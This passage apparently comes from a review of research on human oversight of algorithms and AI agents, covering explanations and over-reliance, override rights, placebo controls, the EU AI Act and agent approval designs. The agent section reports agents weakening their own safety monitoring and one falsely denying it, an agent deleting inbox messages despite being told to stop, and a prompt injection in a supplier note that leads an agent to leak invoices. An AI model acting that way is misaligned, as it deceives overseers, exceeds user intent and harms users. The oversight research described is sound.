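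Participants in the apartment experiments also had little reason to study a strange layout, because they received a flat $1 to $2.50 however well they did. A loan officer who has to answer for a bad loan might examine an unusual case more carefully, but she might also follow the software more often because that is easier to defend afterwards.

Participants in the apartment experiments also had little time to learn, with at most ten practice cases. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) presents learning as a neglected opportunity. A small pilot for the third apartment experiment suggests that people pick up a visible model quickly. Participants who had seen the two-feature model began to give prices close to the model's predictions before seeing them. This is useful if the model is good, but someone who has adopted its rule about bathrooms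 may no longer have the independent view needed to catch its mistakes.

The most serious reply is that nobody designed these explanations to help people check the model's predictions. A coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom shows how the model calculated its price, but not that its training data included few one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms. Someone looking for that sort of mistake can use the coefficients to find it, as the researchers did when they worked out which apartments the model would misprice. But they had time and were examining the rule as a whole, whereas their participants were pricing one apartment after another.

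In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, cited in *Engaging with AI* (2025), Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. On this account, people check an explanation when checking takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. Highlighting words in a beer review doesn't save that effort, because a reader who wants to verify the highlights has to read the whole review anyway.

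### Designs that make people think first

If the trouble is that people stop looking at the case, a designer can have them assess it before any advice appears. The third apartment experiment asked people to estimate the price first, and the harm from visible coefficients disappeared. However, people who saw the coefficients still did no better than people who didn't.

Requiring people to make their own judgement before they see the system's is an example of cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment cited by Raees and Papangelis, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than simply showing explanations did. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. That is a practical problem for a bank, because staff could get around this requirement by typing in anything.

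Another approach is to show evidence on both sides. In a pilot with 150 people, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words in a review that supported the AI's answer in one colour and the words against it in another. People followed wrong advice less than when they saw only the supporting words, presumably because the second colour drew their attention to the rest of the review. Yet their overall accuracy was lower. In the main study, the researchers showed the opposing evidence only when the AI was unsure. Some results suggested that people were then better at choosing when to agree with the AI, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

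The warning about unusual apartments worked best of these designs, moving people away from the model's mistaken prices by about a third of a standard deviation. Among people who got the warning, those who could see the coefficients did no better than those who couldn't, so the improvement came from the warning rather than the explanation. The researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A real system would need a second model to detect unusual cases, and people would get no warning about a mistake on an ordinary-looking case. They might also come to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that the answer is right, but the experiment was too short to show whether this happens.

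Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them, but they haven't tested this. They still see good reasons to build models that people can inspect. A court may need to know that a model doesn't use race, and developers need to find faults. Neither purpose requires showing the coefficients to every loan officer on every application.

### What a convincing result would look like

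A rise in accuracy wouldn't settle the question. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice that is right 80% of the time, and researchers compare three displays. The numbers are invented:

| Display | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| With an explanation that only persuades | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| With an explanation that helps people judge | 85% | 35% | 81% |

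The two explanations produce almost the same accuracy. With the persuasive one, people accept advice more often, whether it is right or wrong, and are no better at telling the difference. The gap between the first two columns stays at 30 points, the same as without an explanation. With the other explanation, it grows to 50 points.

Defenders of explanations would have their evidence if professionals who had used a system for several weeks accepted wrong advice less often with an explanation than with a confidence score alone, while accepting right advice at least as often. The test would need tasks with answers that researchers can check, as when a biopsy confirms or rules out a cancer that software has flagged on a scan. Another group should see sham explanations, which sound plausible but are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. If these worked as well as the real ones, the benefit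 would come from making people pause, and a designer could achieve that more easily by asking users for their own judgement first. If experienced staff with something to lose still accepted both right and wrong advice more often when given explanations, defenders could no longer attribute that pattern to amateur participants, low stakes or short exposure.

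## Whether the power to adjust a decision improves it

A loan officer who notices that her bank's software has counted one loan twice still needs a way to change the result. Giving her one could make her more willing to use the software, make her more satisfied with it, improve her decisions, or make it clearer who should answer for a bad loan. Any of these effects can occur without the others. An officer who can override every refusal might use the software gladly and still approve worse loans than it would have approved by itself.

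### Forecasts that people could change

People often abandon a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have also seen it outperform human forecasters. This is called algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts.

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. A student at the 80th percentile did better than 80% of test-takers. Participants had nine facts about each student and could also use a statistical model based on the same facts. The researchers told them that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants whose average error was 5 percentiles or less earned a $5 bonus, and the bonus fell by $1 for each additional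 5 percentiles of error.

The researchers gave the groups different rules about changing the model's forecasts. One group could use the forecasts freely. Everyone else had to choose at the start whether to use the model for all 20 students or rely on their own judgement for all 20. The last column of the table converts the researchers' test results into standard deviations.

| Rule | Chose the model | Average change by those using it | Forecast error, compared with people who could make no changes |
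|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 32% | None | – |
| Change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 percentiles | About 0.6 smaller |
| Change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount | 73% | 5.3 percentiles | About 0.5 smaller |
| See every forecast and use it freely | No choice to make | 8.2 percentiles | About 0.7 smaller |

People who could make no changes did worse because fewer of them used the model. They were no worse at forecasting than the others.

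### Why two percentiles were enough

The second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts. When they could not change them, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. The last three figures do not differ significantly.

A limit of two percentiles gave people almost no power over the result. Someone who moved every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would cut a typical average error from 17.5 to 15.5 and still earn the same bonus. On average, people also moved the forecasts less than they were allowed to: by 5.0 percentiles with a limit of 10, 2.6 with a limit of 5, and 1.3 with a limit of 2.

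Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much. They think people dislike committing to a method they know will make mistakes, and that being able to step in makes this easier. Even when people could adjust a forecast by at most two percentiles, they could do something about one that looked wrong, though such a small change could hardly have fixed it. The researchers acknowledge that a limit of 1 or 20 percentiles might have produced a different result.

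The preference also applies to forecasts made by people. In a further experiment, being able to make small changes raised the share of people willing to use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share willing to use an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

A bank could exploit this finding by letting loan officers move each score by two points. The officers might use the software more readily, but a customer with a score of 598 would nearly always get the same answer as before.

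### What the changes did to accuracy

The third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether changing the model's forecasts improved them. In a first round of ten forecasts, some people had to use the model's forecasts as they were, some could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could change them as much as they liked. People who could make changes were more satisfied with the process, whether or not the changes were limited, but their forecasts were no more accurate. People who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged had the smallest average error, although the difference was statistically significant only when compared with people who could make unlimited changes.

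For a second round, people chose their own method.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Change the model by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Use the model untouched | 18.2 |
| Change the model freely | 20.3 |
| Ignore the model | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant. Since people chose their own methods, some of the other differences may be due to who chose each method rather than to the methods themselves.

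By a rough calculation, control would have reduced error mainly by getting more people to use the model. Suppose the average errors in the first experiment were 18.2 for the unchanged model, 17.9 for the model with people's changes, and 24.5 for people relying on themselves. If people can't change the model, 32% use it, so the average error is 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5, or about 22.5. If they can change it by up to 10 percentiles, 76% use it, and the average error falls to 0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5, or about 19.5. About 2.8 points of that three-point improvement come from more people using the model, and only 0.2 from their changes to it. If everyone had to use the model unchanged, the error would be 18.2.

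An employer who can require staff to use the model would therefore have little reason to let them change its forecasts, at least for a task like this one. Dietvorst and colleagues answer that staff might become dissatisfied and press for a different system. They also found that people who could change the forecasts in the first round were more willing to use the model untouched in the second (30% against 12%). However, the people who could not change them had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not yet discovered how inaccurate they were at forecasting.

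Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can make them more willing to use it without making the results more accurate. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* describes an experiment in which 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Of those who could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with anything they liked, 77% chose to use the model, compared with 47% of those who could make no changes, but the two groups' errors were about the same. People who could change ten forecasts freely moved them by an average of 4.2 ranks, while those who could move any forecast by up to five ranks moved them by only 1.8 and made smaller errors.

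These participants had no information that the model lacked. A loan officer may have such information, for example a letter showing that the customer has paid off her car loan. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large changes can improve accuracy in these cases. A tight limit on changes would prevent the officer from correcting the model's mistake.

The early American space flights show both the risks and the benefits of full control, according to Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*. The Mercury astronauts asked for manual controls in a capsule that could largely fly itself. Scott Carpenter left the manual and automatic systems on together for ten minutes, ran out of fuel during re-entry and landed 250 miles from his target. On Gordon Cooper's flight, the automatic system failed, but he lined up the capsule and fired the rockets by hand, and landed on target. He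 could not have returned safely if he had only been able to make small adjustments to the automatic system's output.

The same article considers a stop button for self-driving cars and asks, "does that button have to be connected to anything?" If people mainly want to feel that they have a say, a company might give them that feeling without any actual control.

### Settings that do nothing

A placebo control is a setting that does not have the effect it appears to have. Some buttons at pedestrian crossings and in lifts are placebo controls. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (not the Vaccaro of the meta-analyses on people working with AI) studied whether such controls affect how people feel about a social media feed. They ran an interview study and an online study with a system that let people adjust a Twitter feed. One control was a slider for how popular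 the posts should be, and its placebo version showed posts at random.

People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. A placebo control, which had no effect on the feed, raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, people often blamed themselves. If working and placebo controls satisfy users equally, designers can't use satisfaction scores to tell whether users can actually change the feed.

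Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Kristen Vaccaro, returned to the question in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), with 762 people from a random sample of American households. Participants picked topics such as news or sport, then browsed a feed of matching Twitter posts for 60 seconds. The researchers randomly gave each participant a working popularity slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no setting. Some of those with no setting saw the posts in random order instead of newest first.

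This time the effect was much smaller. The researchers estimated that even the two groups that differed most were only about 0.13 points apart on a seven-point scale, with a 96% chance that the difference was below 0.45 points.

### Four explanations for the placebo effect

Hsu and colleagues designed the experiment so that each of four possible explanations predicted a different pattern.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
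|---|---|---|
| Expectations: people expect the slider to improve the feed, and judge the feed accordingly | People who use a slider feel more in control and so more satisfied, even if it is fake | Supported, but the effect was small |
| Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with getting something they want | Using any button raises satisfaction, including the one that swaps two threads | Little support |
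| Sovereignty: people value having a control available | A slider raises satisfaction even among those who never touch it | Not supported for satisfaction |
| Randomness: a shuffled feed is more varied and surprising | A shuffled feed is more satisfying even without a slider | Little support |

The researchers estimated that using the placebo slider raised the chance that someone felt in control from 8% to 12%, and raised satisfaction by a similar amount. But only 28% of the people who had the slider used it, which is one reason providing it made so little difference to average satisfaction.

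The evidence for expectations is less secure than it looks in the table. The researchers randomly chose who got a slider, but people could choose whether to use it. Those who did may already have been more inclined to feel in control. The analysis accounted for some such differences, including how far people believe they control events in their own lives. It didn't account for the expectations themselves, because the researchers feared that asking about them would change them.

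To find out why their result differed from the 2018 one, Hsu and colleagues ran follow-up experiments and combined the results with data from earlier participants who had used their own Twitter accounts, for a total of 123 people. About two thirds of those with a slider used it, yet its effect on satisfaction was still small. People who had a slider but didn't use it felt more in control than people without one, but they were no more satisfied. By feeling in control, they may have meant that they could change the feed, whereas people who moved the slider may have meant that they had changed it.

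The researchers' remaining explanation is that the original slider may have pleased people by giving them more to read. In 2018, participants saw only ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up new ones. In 2025, anyone could see more posts by scrolling. If this explanation is right, the 2018 slider was not entirely a placebo, because it had a useful effect not described on its label.

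Even a weak placebo can do harm if people act as though it works. Facebook once had a setting to share data with "Friends Only", but still passed the data to outside apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. The people in 2018 who blamed themselves for a broken slider's results had no control over those results. Shneiderman hoped that a sense of control would help people take responsibility for their decisions, but a placebo gives them that sense while the company still makes the decision.

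### Working settings that people seldom use

Working controls don't necessarily make people more satisfied either. In *Out of control?* (2023), researchers at the University of Amsterdam had 248 people use a news recommender. Those who could adjust its settings felt more in control but were no more satisfied, and they rarely used the settings. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that the settings on real social media sites had little effect on satisfaction. People often just scrolled quickly past what they didn't want.

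People may leave settings alone because they don't care much about them or because they can't find them. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) showed 75 people a list of 35 Facebook settings, 11 of them made up, and asked which existed. About half did no better than chance. The researchers then asked 36 other people to find particular settings, and everyone struggled with at least one. But after a guided tour of the settings, 94% of this second group changed something.

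This is good evidence that low use doesn't mean low interest. It doesn't show that people would keep adjusting their feeds without a researcher beside them, or that the changes gave them what they wanted. Many participants misunderstood what the settings did, especially those for personalised advertising. This can make a working control almost a placebo, because a user who thinks it stops Facebook from tracking her will feel protected when she isn't.

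People's sense of control may depend more on whether they can directly affect a result than on whether they are told how the system works. *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (2024) reports an experiment with 161 people in which explaining how a recommender worked was not enough to give users a sense of agency, and may have made them feel more powerless than showing them only its results. Adding controls increased their sense of agency, particularly controls that directly changed what they saw.

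A designer can also build control into ordinary use, so that people don't have to find a settings page. In a laboratory study, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, altered a TikTok-style feed. People felt more in control when they had to start each video themselves than when videos played automatically. Splitting the feed into pages had less effect on the measurements, though participants liked that version best. But feeling more in control of a feed doesn't necessarily mean making better choices with it, and there is no agreed right answer to check those choices against.

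### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Professional overrides are easier to judge, because researchers can sometimes find out later that the software was wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide whether the county should investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of future harm.

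The tool labelled a case a "mandatory" investigation if its estimate of the risk that the child would end up in care was 18 or higher. A screener could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. Sheridan and Verplank's scale does not cover this kind of rule, which makes disagreeing with the computer harder than agreeing with it.

The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros in error, leaving parts of some families' histories out of the calculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that screeners had seen with recalculated ones. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced and excluded cases in which screeners had no discretion.

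Screeners took the tool into account. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but chose different ones. Among cases whose recalculated score would have made investigation mandatory, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterward.

Screeners didn't always follow the mandatory label either. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases that had it, and 43% of those that had it only because of the fault. They also often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with an underestimated score but only about 30% of the rest.

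The outcomes of the investigations support the screeners' judgement. A social worker visited each family and decided whether it needed help from the county. Among investigated cases in the same band of scores, more than half of those with underestimated scores led to services, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners therefore seem to have detected real risk, which is a stronger result than agreement with a recalculated score.

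Screeners were less good at noticing scores that were too high. Except in the highest band, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. They still investigated 57% of the families whom the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides, but screeners may also have had good reasons to investigate.

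The recalculated scores show what the model should have produced, but a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family. Some also differed from the originals because information about the adults in a case had changed since the call. If an investigation turned up facts that raised the recalculated score, the screener would appear to have spotted an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the missing data, but they had to work from past records and couldn't rule out every explanation of this kind.

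### Why these overrides worked

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners heard the call themselves and had time to look up the family's records, which held the correct information even when the tool had turned it into a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score. Screeners who have always had a score might not develop that skill, which is the problem Bainbridge described in automated plants.

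The tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had listed its inputs, screeners might have seen the false zeros and reported the fault. But they might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records. This is plausible because in the apartment-pricing experiments, people who saw a model's workings were often worse at catching its mistake. If a system wrote a fluent summary of the file, screeners might be even more tempted to skip the records.

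Overrides in the courts have had less encouraging results. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap between black and white defendants grew after judges began receiving risk scores. This was partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants, and judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more closely. Another study found that Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations tended to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences and discount those that were too harsh.

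The Allegheny study found no sign that screeners' overrides widened racial gaps. After the tool was introduced, screeners investigated black children slightly less often and white children slightly more often. The power to override lets people apply both their knowledge and their prejudices, so an agency has to check how its staff use it.

### The duty of oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These systems include software for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under the wording published by the legal advisers activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias,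 the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations.

An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the rules will cover systems in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced its scoring software in 2026 could therefore keep using it without having to comply with Article 14, unless the software's design changes significantly after the rules take effect.

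People can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can warn loan officers not to trust its scores too much, but it does not control how much time the bank gives them for each file. The bank will also have to make sure that the people overseeing the system are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes, but a competent person with too many files may still approve whatever the system recommends.

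### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 40 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence shows people can't do the job these policies give them. The meta-analyses fit his argument, since people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

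He also argues that oversight rules can make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can point to the official who reviews each decision. If the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that built the algorithm can blame the official for not preventing it. The rule may therefore help an agency adopt a bad system that would otherwise have met more resistance.

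The two-percentile experiment shows how this could happen. Suppose a bank lets its loan officers move each score by two points and makes them sign every decision. The officers might willingly accept this, and the bank would have a human signature on every refusal, although almost none of the officers could have changed the result. Responsibility would look clearer on paper but would fall on the people with the least power over the decision.

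Green and Kak (2021), in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, point out that people are overseeing algorithms that organisations adopted to make up for human failings. If officials judged risk badly enough to need an algorithm, anyone relying on their oversight has to explain why they would be good at judging when the algorithm is wrong.

### What an override needs

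A person who is worse than a model on average can still catch some of its mistakes if she has independent information. The Allegheny screeners had a recorded history and a live caller from which they could learn something the model had missed, so they did not have to be better than the model at weighing hundreds of facts. Dietvorst's forecasters had no such information, which may be why their changes did so little for accuracy.

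Information helps reviewers only if they have time to examine it. Green told the Financial Times that people who review automated decisions to ban Gmail accounts are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Reviewers who are allowed to override a decision may therefore have no chance to find out when they should.

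An officer who must write a page of reasons to depart from the software, but none to follow it, will learn to follow it. Allegheny's rule had some of this effect, yet screeners overrode a third of the mandatory labels, so overriding them cannot have been very hard. Requiring reasons for a sample of all decisions, including those that follow the software, would give people less incentive to agree with it.

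Green could accept all this and keep his objection, because a law that grants the power to override does not by itself provide the information, time or authority to use it well. He would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee it, and he would give the public a chance to review both. A bank could gather such evidence by deliberately corrupting data in old applications and mixing them into its officers' files in a test system, where no customer could be hurt. If officers caught few of the errors, the bank would know that their approval offered little protection.

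The Allegheny case also supports Green on one point. Screeners worked around many of the faulty scores, but De-Arteaga and colleagues don't describe any screener recognising that the tool was broken. Each override applied to only one family, and the database kept returning zeros for others.

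## Whether people can supervise agents on long tasks

Allegheny's screeners judged one family at a time and could look up its records before deciding, whereas someone supervising an AI agent may face hundreds of decisions in an afternoon. An agent built on a language model can take a single instruction, such as "book my trip to Amsterdam", and work through websites, emails, files and payment forms until it finishes or gets stuck. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, but the longest stretches (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

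Such agents strengthen both sides of the debate between Maes and Shneiderman. Maes's argument that people lack the attention to do everything themselves is stronger when an agent can take over hours of work. But Shneiderman wanted small, reversible steps with visible effects, and an agent may take hundreds of steps that the user doesn't see, some of them irreversible. Most products try to satisfy both sides by letting the agent work and giving the user several chances to step in.

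### Seven chances to step in

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a two-day trip to Amsterdam for under £400 and send the itinerary to a client.

| Where she can step in | Example | What she must understand | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | Changing the departure airport | How the agent will turn each step into actions | A few minutes of careful reading |
| Limiting permissions | Forbidding any purchase over £400 | Which future actions the rule will cover | Some thought beforehand, then little |
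| Approving an action | Confirming the payment | What the action will do, given the steps before it | An interruption each time |
| Watching progress | Following the hotel search | Whether the agent is still on course | Continuous |
| Interrupting | Stopping it from booking a hostel | That something is going wrong, before it is too late | Little, if she is already watching |
| Undoing | Cancelling the wrong hotel | What she can still reverse, and until when | Time for repairs, and sometimes money |
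| Reviewing the record | Checking the bookings afterwards | How the agent's actions differ from its report | More the longer the task |

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype that offers most of these. The prototype shows its plan as a list of steps in plain English, which the user can rewrite before pressing "Accept". While the agent works, the user can watch its web browser and take over the mouse at any time. There is no simple way to go back, and several people who tried the prototype wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there.

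### Editing the plan

Reviewing an agent's plan takes little effort because it happens once, before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether it works. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed from the start.

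The table shows how often the agent got the right result in three of the jobs and on average.

| Job | Neither | Edit the plan | Check each action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting and changing alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

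The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it left one exchange out. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but only if they remembered the rule from the tutorial and noticed that the plan broke it. The alarm plan was correct, but participants made it worse. The Japan plan was also correct, but the agent then tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, which participants could catch only by checking its actions.

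The differences between the four averages were not statistically significant. Taking part made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence without making them better at telling good plans from bad ones. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. He et al. think people trusted these plans because they looked clear and logical.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A newer agent would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. Even when the plan was right, the GPT-3.5-turbo agent got about a third of the jobs wrong.

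People seem better at using a plan to say what they want than to find its flaws. In the Magentic-UI study, 12 people familiar with agents each used the prototype for an hour, and they usually edited plans to add their own preferences. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The traveller doesn't need to know how the agent works to know that she would rather fly from Gatwick, but she would need to understand it to find a flaw like the one in the currency plan.

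### Setting limits in advance

Standing rules could spare the user many decisions during the task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving permission. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

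One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
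|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent per person | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action. A request triggered by their own rule may have felt like a sign that the rule was working, but the experiment can't show this. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

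Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it, and blocking an action that suits the user does not protect her.

Rules enforced by software at least bind the agent, whereas an instruction may not. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

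Agents can also read an instruction as permitting more than its author meant. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might merely have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

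Cases like these show why a permission system needs to separate what an agent can do from what its user intended. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend this after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying another 115. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach, not just one action. If the traveller refuses to let the agent buy a ticket from a resale site, for example, she probably doesn't want it to try another. Some limits, such as a ban on changing the monitoring, should hold whatever the instructions seem to allow.

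### Approving one action at a time

An approval request usually describes only the next action, which may look harmless even when the steps before it make it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

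Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays. The most elaborate display quotes the user's original instruction and states the combined effect of the agent's steps, for example that an attachment contains rows from the full invoices. It has the same facts as a complete log but shows the reader how they are connected.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median seconds per decision |
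|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23.4 |
| Instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 38.6 |
| Instruction and combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Connecting the facts may have helped further, but with only 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of these two displays. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of all harmful requests.

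Real requests are often closer to the first row. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The two problems are connected, since people who get hundreds of requests they can't assess have a good reason to switch the requests off.

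If agents asked for approval less often, people would have more time to consider each request. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent scrolls through a page without asking but always asks before uploading a file. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Even so, half of the 12 study participants thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments.

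This approach could greatly reduce the number of requests. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would make about four requests. But a reversible action may still do harm before anyone notices it, and a traveller who can cancel a hotel booking until Friday must notice a mistake by then.

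### Watching, or waiting for a question

Few users want to watch an agent work. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching "defeats the whole purpose", and several wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. Bainbridge's warning about operators who watch automatic plants applies here, since little happens on the screen for long stretches. Herrmann expects people to run many automated processes at once, with no time to oversee each in detail, so he wants monitoring to be necessary only on specific occasions.

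Alternatively, the agent can ask for help when it gets stuck, using thresholds like Horvitz's. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 difficult research questions, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user had hints about how to solve each problem, the share of correct answers rose from 30% to 52%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. The agent's questions don't account for all of the gain, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent failed to produce one.

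An agent can only ask about problems that it detects. The agent that planned to send report.csv detected none, so it did not ask. The user has to notice such mistakes herself, and if she has been answering emails for 40 minutes, she first has to work out what the agent has been doing. Some participants found this easy because Magentic-UI summarises each completed step, but others felt lost when they returned.

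### Reviewing the record

After the task, the user can check the result and the record of how the agent reached it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people did this in the Magentic-UI sessions. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, the participant read and believed the agent's record, which listed three items in a food order when the shopping cart held only two.

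The researchers then designed a display that listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve more people tested it and found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but were hardly any more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the wrong answer was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These figures are imprecise because so few people took part, but they fit the earlier experiments in which explanations made mistakes more convincing. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

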